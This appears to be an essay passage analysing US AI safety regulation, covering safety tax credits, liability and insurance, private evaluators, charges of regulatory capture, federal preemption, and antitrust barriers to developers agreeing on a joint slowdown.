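In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) thinks rewards are more realistic than penalties because American politicians don't want to be seen holding back their own companies. He proposes tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing, and a presidential medal. He also suggests a tax credit of perhaps 10 percent for customers who buy AI services certified as safe. If half of Anthropic's third-quarter sales qualified, the credit would be worth $840 million a quarter to its customers, who might switch to a rival if the company lost its certificate. Keeping those customers could make a six-week delay worthwhile within a few months. But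 taxpayers would have to fund the credit every quarter, and most of the money would reward companies for sales they would have made anyway.

The main objection to research credits, which Arbel discusses, is that companies could claim them for ordinary work on improving models. He replies that companies already spend as much as they want on such work, so it would be irrational to build an elaborate scheme to get a modest subsidy. But an accountant could claim the credit just by filing the same project under a different heading. Arbel also cites a programme that honours American workplaces for safety, whose members have injury rates about 50 percent below average. Safe workplaces are the most likely to apply, so the lower rates are weak evidence that the programme prevents injuries.

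**Liability and insurance.** Courts could make developers pay for the harm they cause, with compulsory insurance for companies too poor to pay. The premium would reflect only the insured amount. If a developer had to carry $10 billion of cover, and skipping its tests added a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster, a fair insurer would charge it $10 million more. That is 1 percent of what it would save by not waiting. The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts add damages to smaller accidents to make up for the disasters that nobody could pay for. If the same carelessness caused ten small accidents for every $500 billion disaster, a court would add $50 billion to the bill for each small one. This gives a large developer a strong reason to be careful, though a judge might find it hard to order $50 billion for an accident that did little damage. The added damages also don't help if the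 disaster happens before any of the smaller accidents.

Amodei would accept private evaluators in place of a government agency, provided the government authorises and inspects them. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed such "regulatory markets" in 2019. Competing evaluators would have a reason to invent better tests, and could pay higher salaries than a government can. But if developers chose and paid the evaluators, the evaluators would be tempted to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors were, and a regulator would have to repeat some of their tests to catch this.

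O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally take opposite sides on how strictly to regulate AI, agree on a compromise: Congress could pass a rule now that takes effect only when AI can do most of the work of complying, such as running tests and writing reports. This would reduce the $35 million paperwork cost in the earlier estimate but not the $1 billion cost of delay, and they accept that regulation can stay expensive after automation. Someone would also have to decide when the rule begins, and the developers would know best what their own models could do. A bigger worry is that the rule may start too late, because a model that can reliably test other models for danger may already be dangerous itself.

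### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect large developers want rules because rules would hurt their competitors. Suppose complying with a law costs every developer $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 10 percent. AI Central makes this charge against the White House accord, whose signatories already have safety teams and board committees. If Congress turns the accord into law, they will have written rules that they already satisfy. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

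The timing also looks suspicious, because cheaper models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, threaten the American developers' prices. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel", but adds that many of the companies' views about safety are "very genuinely held". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, also thinks the companies have both safety and commercial concerns.

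Supporters of regulation can answer that most of these laws exempt small companies. SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and the Kill Switch Act would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in a year. But a company that has just crossed the thresholds gets no protection from them, and a small developer could be exempt even if its model is as dangerous as a large one's. O'Keefe and Frazier hope that automation will shrink smaller companies' disadvantage.

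The developers' motives also matter less than the content of the rules. The treaty on CFCs was good even though DuPont stood to profit from it. It is better to ask which parts of a proposal would help the developers who wrote it even if AI were harmless. Mandatory tests for hacking ability don't seem to, since the largest developers have the most capable models and would fail first. A ban on downloadable models, or a standards committee made up only of the signatories, would deserve much more suspicion.

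Companies can also capture a law by weakening it. They have long wanted preemption, a single federal standard that overrides state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding new duties on audits and incident reports, so a mild federal law could have prevented strict state ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's claim that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of this is extra tax revenue that the group assumes faster adoption of AI would bring. The group's president argues more convincingly that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most.

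Developers seem to be losing this fight. The revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place, and neither of the other two bills overrides them. Some developers have also changed their position. Khan (2026) describes a June blueprint in which OpenAI proposed building the federal law out of recent and pending state ones. Amodei says states should be free to go further than Congress. A company trying to capture the law through weak federal rules wouldn't normally ask for that, though it risks little by supporting strict bills that are unlikely to pass. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. That is somewhat overstated, since ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* lists Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those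 who supported his September essay.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Under American competition law, an agreement between AI developers to hold back new models for six weeks resembles an agreement between bakers to bake less bread. A company can face a criminal fine of up to $100 million, and customers can sue for three times what the agreement cost them.

Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an industry can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition is dangerous. Developers who said the race was making AI unsafe would be using a very similar argument.

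This makes the expected penalty a deterrent to safety. In the running example, waiting together costs each developer $400 million. If each also faces a 10 percent chance of paying $3 billion in damages, the expected cost of joining the pact rises to $700 million, which gives even a developer that completely trusts its rivals a reason to stay out.

Courts are more lenient when rivals set technical standards together than when they restrict output, so developers can probably agree on how to test for a dangerous ability. Pachocki's ceiling is harder to classify, because it is a technical standard that would also stop companies from selling better models. Congress could remove the doubt by passing an exemption, and the Defense Production Act already lets the president approve some voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. Aidan Gomez's objection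 to waivers applies here, since the few companies inside the agreement could use it against everyone else. Officials could reduce that danger by attending the meetings, publishing what the companies agree, and setting an expiry date for the waiver.

A law that orders every developer to wait avoids the antitrust problem, because the developers don't have to agree with each other. The Supreme Court has also protected joint lobbying since 1961, even for laws that restrict competition. Developers can therefore ask Congress together for a delay that they couldn't safely arrange among themselves.
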